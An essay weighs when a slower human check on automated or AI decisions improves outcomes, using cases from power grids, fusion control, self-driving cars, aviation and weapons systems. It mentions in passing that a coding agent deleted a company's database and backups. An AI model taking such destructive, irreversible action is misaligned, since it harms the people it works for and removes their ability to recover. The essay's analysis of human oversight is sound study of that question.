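The relay that disconnected the Sammis–Star line in 2003 divided the line's voltage by its current. A short circuit lowers the voltage and raises the current, so a low ratio normally indicates one. That afternoon, heavy load and low voltage produced a low ratio without a short circuit. Disconnecting the line pushed its load onto others, and similar relays disconnected some of those for the same reason. A line can often carry too much current for several minutes without damage, so operators might have had time to respond if the relays hadn't disconnected the lines. Later North American rules require relay settings that don't interfere with operators' ability to respond. One common way to comply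 is to set the relay to ignore loads up to 150% of the most the line can carry for about four hours.

In Spain, many generators had overvoltage protection that didn't match the rules or the needs of the grid. Some disconnected at voltages they should have tolerated, and some disconnected instantly instead of waiting for a brief spike to pass. Red Eléctrica counts at least nine incorrect disconnections. Load shedding then worked as designed but made the voltage problem worse, because the customers it cut off had been absorbing reactive power. Engineers had designed the scheme for a shortage of generation. There was a shortage by then, but the high voltage had caused it. Bialek reports that blocking the load shedding wouldn't have prevented the blackout.

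A smaller incident in California shows how a short delay can improve a machine's decision. In August 2016 a wildfire caused faults on several power lines, and about 1,200 MW of solar generation was lost. Investigators at the North American Electric Reliability Corporation found that roughly 700 MW of the loss came from inverters, the electronics that connect solar panels to the grid. These inverters had calculated a dangerously low frequency from a distorted signal, although the true frequency had barely changed, and they were set to disconnect instantly. The remedy was to make them measure for longer before disconnecting.

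The waiting time is a compromise, since waiting too long during a real fault may damage equipment. But these cases are evidence that an automatic decision is not better just because it comes sooner. None of the devices learned its behaviour, and engineers could trace each wrong action to a setting or a calculation and correct it.

### Learned controllers for fusion plasma

Learned controllers have taken over some tasks that were already too fast for people. One is controlling a tokamak, a doughnut-shaped fusion machine that uses magnetic fields to hold a very hot gas called plasma. Instabilities in the plasma can grow within milliseconds (*Reconstruction-free magnetic control of DIII-D plasma with deep reinforcement learning*, 2025). A late correction can make an instability worse, because the delay puts it out of step with the motion it is meant to counter, a problem called phase lag.

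Degrave and colleagues, in *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning* (2022), trained a neural network by trial and error in a simulator, then connected it to the TCV tokamak in Switzerland. The network controlled 19 magnetic coils and sent new commands 10,000 times a second. An average simple human reaction takes 231 milliseconds, during which the network would send about 2,300 commands. A conventional controller started each plasma before handing over to the network, which held the plasma in several shapes and at one point kept two separate plasmas in the machine.

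People worked before and after each run, which lasted only a few seconds. They chose the target shape, wrote the reward that the network learned to maximise, and penalised conditions that might harm the machine. Between runs, they could study the results for as long as they liked.

In *Avoiding fusion plasma tearing instability with deep reinforcement learning* (2024), Seo and colleagues used a learned controller to prevent tearing instabilities, which break up the magnetic field that holds the plasma and can end the run. At DIII-D, a tokamak in San Diego, one network estimated the chance of an instability up to 300 milliseconds ahead. A second network adjusted the heating and the shape of the plasma to keep that chance below a threshold while holding the pressure as high as possible. A person could perhaps have pressed a stop button within 300 milliseconds, but couldn't have chosen a new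 combination of heating and shape. The researchers decided how to balance pressure against risk beforehand, when they set the threshold.

Other groups have followed. *Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Fusion Scenario Development* (2026) cites work on learned magnetic control for DIII-D and for China's EAST, HL-3 and EXL-50U tokamaks. The DIII-D researchers trained a controller to work directly from raw magnetic measurements, without first reconstructing the plasma's shape, and planned how it would fit into the machine's existing control system. Some projects use learning for narrower tasks. *Reinforcement learning for vertical position control on the EXL-50U spherical tokamak* (2026) concerns only the plasma's height. *Real-time virtual circuits for plasma shape control via neural network emulators* (2026) uses neural networks on Britain's MAST Upgrade to calculate, during the run, which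 combinations of coil currents will change one feature of the plasma's shape.

These experiments are good evidence that learned controllers can control a plasma, but they can't show the benefit of removing a person, since no person ever did this job. The relevant comparison is with fixed-rule controllers, which were already fast enough. An experimental tokamak is also a low-risk place to try a new method, because losing the plasma usually ruins only one short run. In a larger machine, it could cause serious damage.

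### Learned controllers where people have time

Cooling a data centre is slow enough for a person to make every decision. In 2016 Google tested a learned system that recommended cooling settings for operators to review and apply, but the operators found that this took too much effort. In 2018 Google and its DeepMind laboratory described a version that applied the settings itself. Every five minutes the system read thousands of sensors, predicted the effect of possible actions and chose those expected to save the most energy within safety limits. The plant's local controls checked each instruction against limits the operators had set, and operators could take back control at any time.

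A person could easily decide within five minutes, but a decision every five minutes adds up to 288 a day, so approvals alone would have used up an operator's entire daily alarm limit in Emerson's table. Workload, more than speed, was therefore the reason for moving the person from in the loop to on the loop. Google reported average energy savings of about 30%, up from 12% when the automatic version started. It credited the improvement to more data, so the figure doesn't measure the savings lost to the operators' delay.

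On power grids, people still make most of the decisions that take minutes, and learned controllers for this work have mostly run in simulation. The French grid operator RTE has organised competitions in which AI agents keep a simulated grid running by rerouting power. In a 2021 edition, agents also had to raise an alarm when they predicted they would lose control, early enough for a person to step in. Each agent had a limited number of alarms, so it couldn't raise them constantly. No operators took part, so the competition tested whether an agent could raise an alarm in time, but not whether a person could then take over and save the grid.

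## What happens when a vehicle or aircraft waits for a person?

Grid operators are at their desks when something goes wrong, but the driver of an automated car may be reading a message. A driverless taxi may need guidance from somebody in another city. Pilots are usually alert and well trained, but they can have very little time to act.

Engineers sort automated cars into levels by how much the driver must do. At Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must watch the road at all times. At Level 3, the driver may do something else until the car signals them to take over. A Level 4 car needs no driver within its permitted area and conditions. These cars generally use learned models to recognise what is around them, whereas most of the aircraft systems in this section follow fixed rules.

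### How long do drivers need?

Takeover time runs from the car's takeover request until the driver deliberately starts to control the car. Researchers usually count the driver as having started once they turn the wheel more than 2 degrees or press the brake pedal more than 10% of the way. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviews 100 articles on the subject and contrasts two sets of measurements.

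| | Manufacturers' reports | Published studies |
|---|---|---|
| Takeover cases | 1,143 | 520 |
| Average takeover time | 1.14 s | 2.72 s |
| Range of averages | 0.83 to 3.10 s, by manufacturer | 0.69 to 19.79 s, by study |

The two sets differ mainly in who was driving and what they were doing. Manufacturers test their cars on real roads with trained drivers, who are paid to watch for trouble and often have a hand near the wheel. Many of the published studies put volunteers in a simulator and had them do something else, such as watch a video, until the request came. Companies also choose how to measure the time, and some have reported only an upper limit, such as "less than one second".

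An ordinary driver in a Level 3 car is more like the volunteers than the test drivers, so 2.72 seconds is the better guide, though it may still be too short. The 520 cases match a meta-analysis of 129 studies by Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*. Martens and Zhang (2020), in *Transition from automated to manual driving*, caution that these are averages, so individual drivers could have taken much longer. The participants also knew they were in an experiment and probably expected something to happen.

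Zhang and colleagues found shorter takeover times when the situation was urgent, when drivers had already done one takeover in the same experiment, and when the request included a sound or a vibration. They found longer times when drivers were holding a device or looking at another task, and no consistent effect of age. *Systematic review and meta analysis of take over time* pooled 51 studies and associated takeover alerts with times about 65% shorter. Head-up displays, which project information into the driver's view of the road, were associated with times about 15% shorter. An alert therefore probably saves more time than a head-up display. However, much of this evidence comes from comparing studies that also differed in other ways.

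Like other human response times, takeover times have a long tail of slow responses. If a group of drivers averages 2.72 seconds with a standard deviation of 1.5 seconds, and their times follow a log-normal curve, about 16% of them would take longer than 4 seconds and about 2% longer than 7. Zhang and colleagues also found that times varied more in conditions with a longer average, so a designer who allows the same safety margin for every situation will leave too little time in the slower ones.

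### How much warning is enough?

The time budget for a takeover is how long the car would take to reach the problem if it kept its speed and lane. Many experiments use 7 seconds. Liang and colleagues cite studies in which drivers given 7 seconds had a poor grasp of the traffic around them. Researchers' recommended budgets range from 5 to 15 seconds.

Drivers given more time to take over respond more slowly, but they usually drive better once they do. A longer takeover time is therefore not always a bad sign, because the driver may be using it to check the mirrors. Drivers given little time respond quickly but tend to overreact, for example by swerving.

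A fast response can also be the wrong one. In a simulator study, *What Happens When Autonomous Vehicle Technology Fails?*, after the automation failed, more than three-quarters of drivers accelerated and steered instead of braking. A third of those drivers later recalled braking. Half of all participants did not notice the visual warning, although they also had an audible one.

After starting to steer, a driver still has to brake or change lanes to complete the takeover. Liang and colleagues subtracted the takeover times from the time budgets that earlier studies recommended and found an average of 6 seconds left over, more than twice those studies' average takeover time of 2.65 seconds. One of the studies compared margins of 3, 4, 5 and 6 seconds, and 4 seconds was the shortest that met its limit on collisions.

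Beyond some point, extra time stops making the takeover safer. Drivers may also mistake a very early request for a false alarm and ignore it. Liang and colleagues therefore propose an inverted U, in which outcomes improve with a longer time budget, peak and then slowly decline. They have not measured this curve, and they expect much of the decline to be in comfort and efficiency. They recommend that cars predict how long each driver will need and add a margin, which would require a reliable prediction before each request.

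Even a perfect prediction would not help if the car detected the problem too late. At 130 km/h, a car covers about 250 metres in 7 seconds and 540 metres in 15. It can easily warn the driver that far ahead of a motorway exit, which is on its map, but its sensors may not detect a fallen ladder until the car is much closer.

### Half a second before leaving the lane

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios*, tested two Level 2 cars on a closed track in China, driving them round bends at 60 to 120 km/h and towards stationary obstacles at 60 or 100 km/h. On the fastest bends, the cars gave warnings only 0.42 to 0.79 seconds before drifting out of their lane. An alert person can press a button in that time, but the average driver in the published studies would not yet have touched the controls. The cars also switched off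 their lane-keeping as soon as they gave the warning.

Neither car issued a formal takeover request, so the researchers treated the cars' warnings as requests. The cars gave no warning for some obstacles. At 60 km/h, neither car recognised an overturned vehicle, a traffic cone or a cardboard box.

The study's conclusion that drivers need at least 1.87 seconds to take over steering and 4.12 seconds to take over braking is weaker than these observations, because the researchers calculated both figures rather than measuring them. When a car failed to recognise a danger, its driver took control, on average, 1.40 seconds before the collision would have happened. To this the researchers added 0.47 seconds, the figure for one of the lane warnings, for steering, and 2.72 seconds, the average from earlier studies, for braking. But the drivers had been told to wait until a collision was 2 seconds away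 or less, so the 1.40 seconds partly reflects that instruction. The study also had only two drivers, both young, experienced and fully briefed.

A real crash described by Li and colleagues shows how little even a quick driver can do in a few seconds. In October 2022, a Level 2 car left a motorway for a curved ramp at 111 km/h without slowing down. Its automatic steering switched off without warning 2.4 seconds before the crash. The driver braked and steered 1.65 seconds later, faster than the average in published studies, but still hit the guardrail at 87 km/h. The driver should have been watching the road, and an attentive one might have braked before the ramp. But once the steering had switched off, even a driver who reacted in 1.14 seconds, the average for test drivers, would have had little more than a second to slow down.

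### When hundreds of taxis needed answers

Waymo's driverless taxis have nobody at the wheel to take over. In an ambiguous situation, a taxi can request remote assistance, and a person elsewhere answers a question or suggests a route while the car continues to drive itself.

On 20 December 2025 a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. In some cases, though, a car asked a person to confirm that it was safe to cross, and waited for the answer. Waymo (2026) gave this account of the day to California's public utilities regulator:

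| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12:00 PM | The first dark signals appear, and the cars cross them without notable trouble |
| 3:00 PM | Waymo starts recalling some cars because its own buildings have lost power |
| 5:00 PM | Requests for confirmation rise far above normal, and answers slow down |
| 5:55 PM | Waymo suspends the service and starts parking or recalling its cars |

Between noon and 11 PM, 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops that lasted at least two minutes and in which, by the regulator's definition, the car could not continue without help. The car drove on by itself after more than 96% of these stops, and staff or emergency workers had to move it after the rest. The city's transportation authority, SFCTA, counted at least 63 such retrievals, which is consistent with Waymo's percentage. SFCTA also reported that more than 1,500 robotaxis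 stalled, but it seems to have mistaken the number of stops for the number of cars.

The 1,593 stops include cars held up by traffic jams, other drivers' mistakes and ordinary obstructions such as a congested merge, as Waymo points out, so the count does not measure human delay. Waymo has not published how long people took to answer, how many stops were due to waiting for them or how long the cars blocked traffic. *Autonomously navigating the real world*, also from Waymo, reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, so most crossings evidently went well.

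Stopping in a junction was not safe, and some of the harm fell on people who weren't in the cars. According to SFCTA, at least three Waymo cars got in the way of emergency services. They delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them at the substation.

Hiring faster assistants would not have helped much. In February 2026 Waymo had about 70 assistants on duty at any time for a fleet of more than 3,000 cars. That is enough when cars need help at different times, but in a blackout they all need the same help at once.

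Waymo's main fix was to let staff mark a whole region as having a blackout. This gives the cars there enough context to cross dark traffic signals with fewer requests for confirmation, so one decision replaces hundreds of separate ones. Waymo also added an internal alert for sudden rises in these requests so that managers can act sooner. On the day of the blackout, they took almost an hour from the surge to suspend the service.

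The fix is probably a good one, but Waymo hasn't reported how often an assistant stopped a car from making a crossing it shouldn't have made, so nobody outside the company can tell how much safety the confirmations added.

### Network latency and the time to answer

In 2026 the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators* compared seven American companies that use remote assistance. The companies reported these one-way network latencies between the car and the assistant:

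| Company | Usual latency | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100 to 140 ms | 500 ms |
| Waymo, assistants in the US | 150 ms | not given |
| Waymo, assistants in the Philippines | 250 ms | not given |
| Nuro | 200 ms | not given |
| Motional | 300 ms from the car, 80 ms back | not given |
| Zoox | not given | 333 ms |
| Aurora and Tesla | not given | not given |

These figures exclude the time a person needs to look at the scene and decide. Waymo told the senator that the whole exchange takes "a matter of seconds" on average. If it takes five seconds, signal delay accounts for 0.3 seconds with an assistant in the US and 0.5 seconds with one in the Philippines, so moving every assistant to the US would shorten the exchange by only 4%. Clearer questions or more staff on busy days could easily save more time.

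The senator's office is right that old information can mislead a remote assistant and that no federal standard limits the delay. It cites research suggesting that a 300 ms delay can make remote driving dangerous. But remote driving needs continuous corrections, while remote assistance usually needs one answer, often about a car that has already stopped. The car also keeps braking and steering itself while it waits. Tesla is an exception because its staff can, as a last resort, drive a car remotely at up to 10 miles an hour. At that speed, a car moves about 1.3 metres in 300 ms, which matters in a tight space.

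A vehicle that doesn't need a person's answer is the better safeguard. Interiano (2026) wrote in *Aurora's Responses to Request for Information* that if nobody responds to one of Aurora's driverless trucks, it should still make a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the motorway. Waymo wrote, in a reply published with Aurora's, that its cars settle most of their questions themselves before an assistant answers. These are the companies' own descriptions, and all seven companies refused to tell the senator how often their vehicles ask for help.

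### The school bus

A person's quick answer doesn't help if it is wrong. On the morning of 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus that was picking up children. The bus had its red lights flashing and its stop arms out, and Texas law required traffic in both directions to wait. The car asked a remote assistant in Michigan whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past, according to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the US accident investigation agency. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and nobody crashed.

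Senator Markey's office asked whether a slow connection had given the assistant outdated information. That seems unlikely, because the bus was standing still with its signals on and a picture a fraction of a second old would have shown the same thing. The NTSB hasn't yet determined the cause, but a blurred image or a hasty glance would fit the known facts at least as well.

The car was right to stop and could have stayed there until the bus left, so a late answer would have done little harm. The case also weakens the companies' assurance that their cars reject dangerous advice. A car can refuse to drive into a cyclist it has detected, but this car had requested help because it could not reliably identify what was in front of it.

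Waymo's cars have passed school buses in other incidents, and it isn't clear how many involved an assistant. The company updated its software in late 2025. According to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*, the US road safety regulator opened an inquiry in November 2026 into whether the update had worked, because most of the reported incidents had happened after it.

### Aircraft that pull up by themselves

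Aircraft designers have handled the pilot's response time in very different ways. The table compares three systems, all of which follow fixed rules.

| System | Pilot response the design assumes | If the pilot does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic ground-collision avoidance | None | The aircraft pulls up by itself |
| Collision warning between aircraft | Within 5 seconds | The aircraft stays on its course |
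| The 737 MAX's original nose-down system | Within 4 seconds | The system keeps pushing the nose down |

The US Air Force began fitting automatic ground-collision avoidance to its F-16 fighters in 2014. The system continually predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with a stored map of the terrain. If the system calculates that the aircraft is about to reach the last point from which it can recover, it rolls the wings level and pulls up, though the pilot can override it.

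Earlier systems only warned the pilot, so they had to allow time for a reaction. A fighter diving at 45 degrees and 250 metres a second loses about 180 metres of height every second, so a warning that gives the pilot two seconds to react has to sound about 350 metres above the height at which an automatic recovery would begin. Fighter pilots often fly low on purpose, so many of those warnings would be false alarms, and a pilot who has heard dozens of false alarms may not react to a real warning. An automatic system can wait until almost any pilot would already have pulled up, so it activates unnecessarily much less often.

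The F-16's automatic ground collision avoidance system works even when the pilot can't respond. In 2016 a student pilot over Arizona passed out during a hard turn, and his F-16 went into a steep dive. His instructor radioed him to recover, but it was the system that pulled the aircraft up. The benefit is hard to dispute in a case like this, because an unconscious pilot would almost certainly have hit the ground. The Air Force credits the system with saving more than ten pilots.

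This success doesn't carry over easily to other emergencies. When an aircraft is about to hit the ground, levelling the wings and climbing is nearly always right, and the terrain is fixed and mapped. When a car is about to hit something, the right response may be either braking or swerving, and the surrounding traffic is moving.

### Collision warnings that assume five seconds

Airliners carry a system called TCAS, which tracks nearby aircraft by radio. If two aircraft are on course to come too close, it tells one crew to climb and the other to descend, typically 15 to 35 seconds before they would meet. The calculation assumes that the pilots start the manoeuvre within 5 seconds. If the situation changes and TCAS gives a second instruction, it assumes they respond within 2.5 seconds, because they are already alert.

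Suppose a crew gets an instruction to climb 25 seconds before their aircraft would meet another. Under the design assumptions, the crew accelerates upwards at a quarter of the force of gravity until the aircraft is climbing at 1,500 feet a minute. They gain about 460 feet before the aircraft pass if they start after 5 seconds, but only about 340 feet if they start after 10. The extra 5 seconds reduces the separation gained from the climb by roughly a quarter, though the other crew's descent may make up for it.

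In 2007, Kuchar and Drumm of MIT's Lincoln Laboratory reported how crews near Boston had responded to instructions to climb from TCAS, the aircraft collision-avoidance system. Only about 13% responded as quickly and strongly as TCAS's designers assumed. Most of the others moved the right way but later or more gently, and nearly a quarter moved the opposite way. Some of these pilots may have had the other aircraft in sight and judged there was no danger. Even so, the figures show that a design assumption about people can be wrong most of the time without causing regular accidents, provided the design has enough margin.

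The margin does not help if a crew follows a conflicting instruction. On 1 July 2002 a Russian airliner and a cargo jet were converging over Überlingen in southern Germany. The air traffic controller, who was covering two workstations alone, noticed late and told the Russian crew to descend. Seconds later, TCAS told them to climb and told the cargo crew to descend. The Russian crew promptly obeyed the controller, so both aircraft descended and collided, killing all 71 people on board. International rules now explicitly require crews to follow TCAS when it conflicts with a controller.

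Designers have since made these systems depend less on pilots responding quickly. Since 2009 Airbus has offered an autopilot mode that flies the TCAS manoeuvre while the crew watches. ACAS X, a newer family of warning systems, chooses its advice from a table that engineers computed by optimising over a very large number of possible encounters. The model used to compute the table treats the pilot's response time as uncertain instead of fixed, so the advice allows for a crew that reacts late.

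### The four-second assumption behind the 737 MAX

Boeing added a system called MCAS to the 737 MAX to push the nose down when the aircraft was pitched up too steeply. It moved the stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, and took its reading from a single sensor on the side of the nose. If that sensor failed, MCAS could push the nose down in normal flight.

In line with regulators' guidance, Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would recognise the unwanted movement and respond within four seconds. Partly for that reason, Boeing rated the failure in normal flight as "major", two levels below "catastrophic". That rating allowed Boeing to rely on one sensor.

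MCAS moved the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees at a time, at 0.27 degrees a second. A pilot who responded after four seconds would have to correct about 1.1 degrees, and one who took ten seconds would have to correct the full 2.5. If the pilot corrected the movement with the switches on the control column, MCAS waited five seconds and then started again. It stopped for good only if the crew cut off electric power to the stabiliser.

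The assumption failed in two crashes. In the first, on 29 October 2018, the captain of Lion Air flight 610 countered MCAS more than 20 times before he handed control to the first officer. The aircraft crashed into the sea soon afterwards, killing 189 people. Neither pilot cut off power to the stabiliser motor. Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual, so the crew had no way of knowing what was moving the stabiliser.

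The crew of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 did know about it, because Boeing had issued instructions after the first crash. On 10 March 2019 they decided to cut off the power to the stabiliser's electric motor about 35 seconds after MCAS first activated. By then the aircraft was badly out of trim and flying so fast that they couldn't move the stabiliser back by hand. They appear to have restored the power so they could use the motor. MCAS pushed the nose down again, and all 157 people on board died. The crew had also left the engines at take-off power, which made the hand wheel harder to turn, so the 35 seconds can't explain the whole accident.

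Four seconds might have been reasonable for a pilot who faced only a moving stabiliser, but the crews in the accidents also had to diagnose a confusing fault. The failed sensor set off airspeed and altitude alerts and made the control column vibrate, which warns of a stall. The US National Transportation Safety Board found in 2019 that Boeing had simulated the unwanted stabiliser movement without the sensor failure that would cause it, and so without the other alerts. Boeing's tests therefore measured something close to a reaction time rather than the time a crew would need to diagnose the fault.

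Boeing had some evidence of the problem years earlier. A congressional investigation found that in 2012 one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to MCAS in a simulator and judged the result catastrophic. One slow response doesn't prove that an average response time is wrong, but the slowest pilots matter more than the average one when a late response can destroy the aircraft.

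US regulators grounded the aircraft for 20 months. Pilots now get training on MCAS, but Boeing also changed the system so that it depends less on how fast they react. MCAS now compares two sensors and stays off if they disagree. It acts only once each time the nose rises too far, and pilots can overcome it by pulling back on the control column.

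## When does a slower human decision improve the outcome?

A person who checks a machine's decision delays it and sometimes blocks a good one. The check improves the outcome only if it prevents enough harm to make up for both. Pilots had nothing to gain by hesitating over the 737 MAX's faulty system, but the operators at Three Mile Island would have done better to wait before they cut back the cooling water. Military decisions are the hardest to judge because both late and wrong decisions can kill people.

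### Weighing a human check

Suppose a machine proposes an action and a person can refuse it. On average, the check is worthwhile if

$$e \times c \times H > D + V$$

Here *e* is the share of the machine's proposals that are wrong, *c* is the share of those errors that the person catches, and *H* is the harm avoided by each catch. *D* is the average harm per proposal from delay, and *V* is the average harm per proposal from vetoing good actions.

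The US Army's Patriot system, which shoots down missiles and aircraft, follows fixed rules. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Patriot units fired on nine Iraqi missiles and two friendly aircraft, so 18% of their engagements were mistakes, according to *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007).

At the same error rate, 1,100 engagements would involve 900 missiles and 200 friendly aircraft. The other figures here are invented. If the crews catch half of the errors, the delay lets 3% of the missiles through, and the crews wrongly refuse to fire at another 2%, the check saves 100 aircraft and lets 45 missiles through. The check is well worthwhile if a missile does as much harm as the loss of an aircraft. Any one of the changes below reverses that conclusion. Harm is measured in lost aircraft.

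| Change to the example | Harm prevented | Harm added | Worthwhile? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 45 | Yes |
| Crews catch 20% of errors instead of 50% | 40 | 45 | No |
| Delay lets 10% of missiles through instead of 3% | 100 | 108 | No |
| The error rate is 5% instead of 18% | 28 | 52 | No |
| Each missile does three times as much harm | 100 | 135 | No |

A catch rate of 20% is not far-fetched, since Anthropic's testers refused only 13.6% of the dangerous commands.

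The error rate also depends on the ratio of real threats to friendly traffic. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, noted that the nine Iraqi missiles flew among about 41,000 flights by friendly aircraft. Patriot shot down only about one friendly flight in 20,000, but with so few missiles, two of its 11 engagements were mistakes. If Iraq had fired 900 missiles, the same two mistakes would have been 0.2% of engagements. A crew that caught half of those mistakes would have saved one aircraft and, with the delays and vetoes in the example, let 45 missiles through.

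A slower check is worthwhile only if it helps the person catch more errors or veto fewer good actions. The extra time can help because the situation becomes clearer by itself, as when an aircraft turns and no longer looks like a missile, or because the person can apply knowledge that the machine lacks.

### The case for taking people out

Hill and Gerras, professors at the US Army War College, argue in *Lucy in the Chocolate Factory* that people will degrade weapons systems that work at machine speed. They write that even if human judgement is better, a battle with masses of drones and sensors will require decisions faster than people can make them. Each late approval means the next decision is based on older information, so the delays compound.

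The paper predicts that overloaded people will cope by approving recommendations in batches, accepting them without scrutiny, or changing the system's settings without permission so fewer decisions reach them. Its title refers to a television comedy in which two workers on an overloaded production line start hiding the chocolates they can't wrap. In the inequality, overload increases the harm from delay and lowers the share of errors caught.

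The essay is an argument and doesn't measure either effect. Its best evidence is the account of an Israeli officer who used Lavender, an AI system that reportedly selected bombing targets in Gaza. The officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target and feeling like nothing more than "a stamp of approval". This supports the claim that overloaded reviewers stop reviewing, but it doesn't show that the strikes would have gone better without reviewers. An army in that position could also slow down or assign more reviewers.

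An opinion article in The Cipher Brief, a US national security publication, argues more narrowly for removing people from some cyber operations first. It cites an industry tracker of the average time between the disclosure of a software flaw and the first attack using it. That time fell below a year in about 2021, below a month in 2025 and below a day in 2026, and the tracker projects one minute by 2028. AI tools can now write a fix, but a person usually has to approve it.

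A ten-minute review uses less than 1% of the time available if attackers need a day, but it is useless if they need only a minute. Workload may become a problem sooner than speed, because AI tools find flaws in large batches. One batch described in the article contained more than 500 serious flaws. At ten minutes each, a single reviewer would need more than 83 hours to approve the repairs.

The article's stronger point is that a reviewer who can't verify the machine's work adds delay without adding safety. If *c* is close to zero, even a very short delay isn't worthwhile. The article's example, which doesn't involve AI, is Microsoft's use of engineers in China to maintain US government systems. Microsoft hired Americans to enter the engineers' changes, but the Americans often didn't understand the code. Another hour per change wouldn't have helped them much because they lacked the knowledge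 to check it.

The article accepts that some reviewers catch real errors, including obvious ones that AI is bad at recognising, and recommends keeping those reviewers. It starts with cyber operations because mistakes there put fewer lives directly at risk. But some of those mistakes are permanent, as PocketOS found when a coding agent deleted its database and backups. The article also recommends separating reversible from irreversible actions, and that distinction is a better guide than whether an action happens on a computer or a battlefield.

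### When both sides speed up

The main reply to these arguments is that speed can escalate a conflict before anyone can stop it. Suppose one country's automatic defences mistake a patrol drone for an attack and fire. The other country's defences detect a real missile and fire back. That decision, and every one after it, is correct given the information available. By the time a person on either side understands what happened, the two countries may be at war. Some writers call this a "flash war", after the flash crash of 2010. The exchange could pause trading for five seconds during that crash, but nobody has similar authority over both sides' armies.

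This possibility greatly increases *H* for the first shot, because the harm avoided includes everything that would have followed. It also makes waiting more valuable, because a commander can still fire until the time budget runs out but usually can't undo a shot.

People who favour faster systems answer that an enemy may not wait, and that a reputation for hesitating could invite an attack. Both sides can be right because, as with trading firms, each country may gain by being faster than its rival, even though both are worse off if both speed up. No known war has started through automatic systems reacting to one another, so estimates of the risk rest on judgement. The closest evidence comes from false alarms about nuclear attack.

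### Three nuclear false alarms

*False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) describes three cases in which people had minutes to decide whether a warning was real. The warning systems followed fixed rules.

On 9 November 1979, US missile crews received warning of a massive Soviet strike. The warning came from a training tape that somebody had loaded into a computer at the command centre in Colorado. US leaders looked at the raw data from their early-warning satellites, as the procedure required, and saw no launches. They needed time to check this independent evidence, which exposed the mistake.

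Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported that the US had launched a missile, and then four more. The satellite had probably detected sunlight reflecting off high clouds. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, who commanded the bunker that had to validate such warnings, judged the alarm false because he reasoned that nobody would start a nuclear war with just five missiles. He had also been told to expect an all-out attack, and he didn't completely trust the new system, according to WGBH's *Stanislav Petrov, the Man Who Saved the World, Dies at 77* (2017).

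Petrov's decision is mainly evidence for the value of human knowledge, since his reasons for doubting the alarm applied as soon as he saw how few missiles the system reported. Soviet ground radars gave leaders at most 15 minutes' warning, and the new satellites, which caused the false alarm, were meant to extend this to about 30. The extra time also helped Petrov, because in the minutes after the alarm the radars detected nothing, which supported his judgement.

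It's less certain that Petrov prevented a war. Forden and colleagues say it is unclear who had the authority to launch, and the warnings may have reached the General Staff automatically. Other officers might also have rejected the alarm. We also can't estimate from these cases how often people catch such errors, because a missed one would probably go unrecorded.

On 25 January 1995, Russian radars detected a scientific rocket from Norway that looked like a US Trident missile. Russian leaders reportedly tracked it for about ten minutes before they ended the alert. A Trident launched from the Atlantic could have destroyed Moscow less than ten minutes after the radars first detected it, so the leaders used roughly all the time they had. Waiting helped because the rocket's path gradually showed that it was harmless. The leaders also had satellite evidence that the US hadn't launched its land-based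 missiles.

### Patriot's two mistakes

On the night of 22 March 2003, a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado that was returning to base, killing its crew of two. The battery's computer had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The Tornado was descending towards the battery, and its identification equipment, which should have answered an electronic challenge, had probably lost power.

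The Patriot crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire, according to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004). The inquiry found that if they had delayed firing, Patriot would probably have reclassified the aircraft when its flight path changed. This is the best evidence that delay itself can help, because the crew wouldn't have needed any new knowledge. But waiting might have killed them if a real missile had been coming.

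Better information could have saved the Tornado too. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the US, so the Patriot crew couldn't see the wider airspace, which the inquiry thought would have made them more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft. The Army had also trained crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Hawley reports that earlier tests had revealed Patriot's classification problems, but developers hadn't fully fixed them and crews' training didn't cover them. *Machine Failing* (2024) likewise attributes the Patriot shootings partly to flaws in how the military buys and develops software. Better software would have lowered the error rate without adding any delay.

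After losing the Tornado, commanders tried to add a delay by keeping the launchers on standby, so that somebody could take a second look before the system fired (Hawley, 2017, *Patriot Wars*). Radar interference then produced a false missile track. An officer at battalion level ordered the launchers to "ready", meaning only to prepare them, but the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. Its missile destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot. The extra step gave no protection because the officer had either forgotten or never known what the order would do.

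The Air Force then required Patriot units to get its approval for every shot. Hawley points out that an incoming ballistic missile often leaves too little time for this, so the rule effectively removed Patriot from combat. The delay did no harm only because Iraq happened to fire no more missiles that Patriot needed to stop. Both Hawley and the Defense Science Board wanted operators to have more control, but accepted that a heavy missile attack would require a largely automatic system.

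### The Minab school strike

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war with Iran, two US missiles hit an elementary school in the city of Minab, killing more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. US planners were using Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines intelligence from many sources and uses AI, reportedly including Anthropic's language model, to help choose targets.

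US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds. This rate doesn't show how long people spent reviewing each target. Fifty teams working in parallel for 24 hours would have had 72 minutes for each target, and planners could have reviewed many of them weeks before the war. But some targets may have received only a glance.

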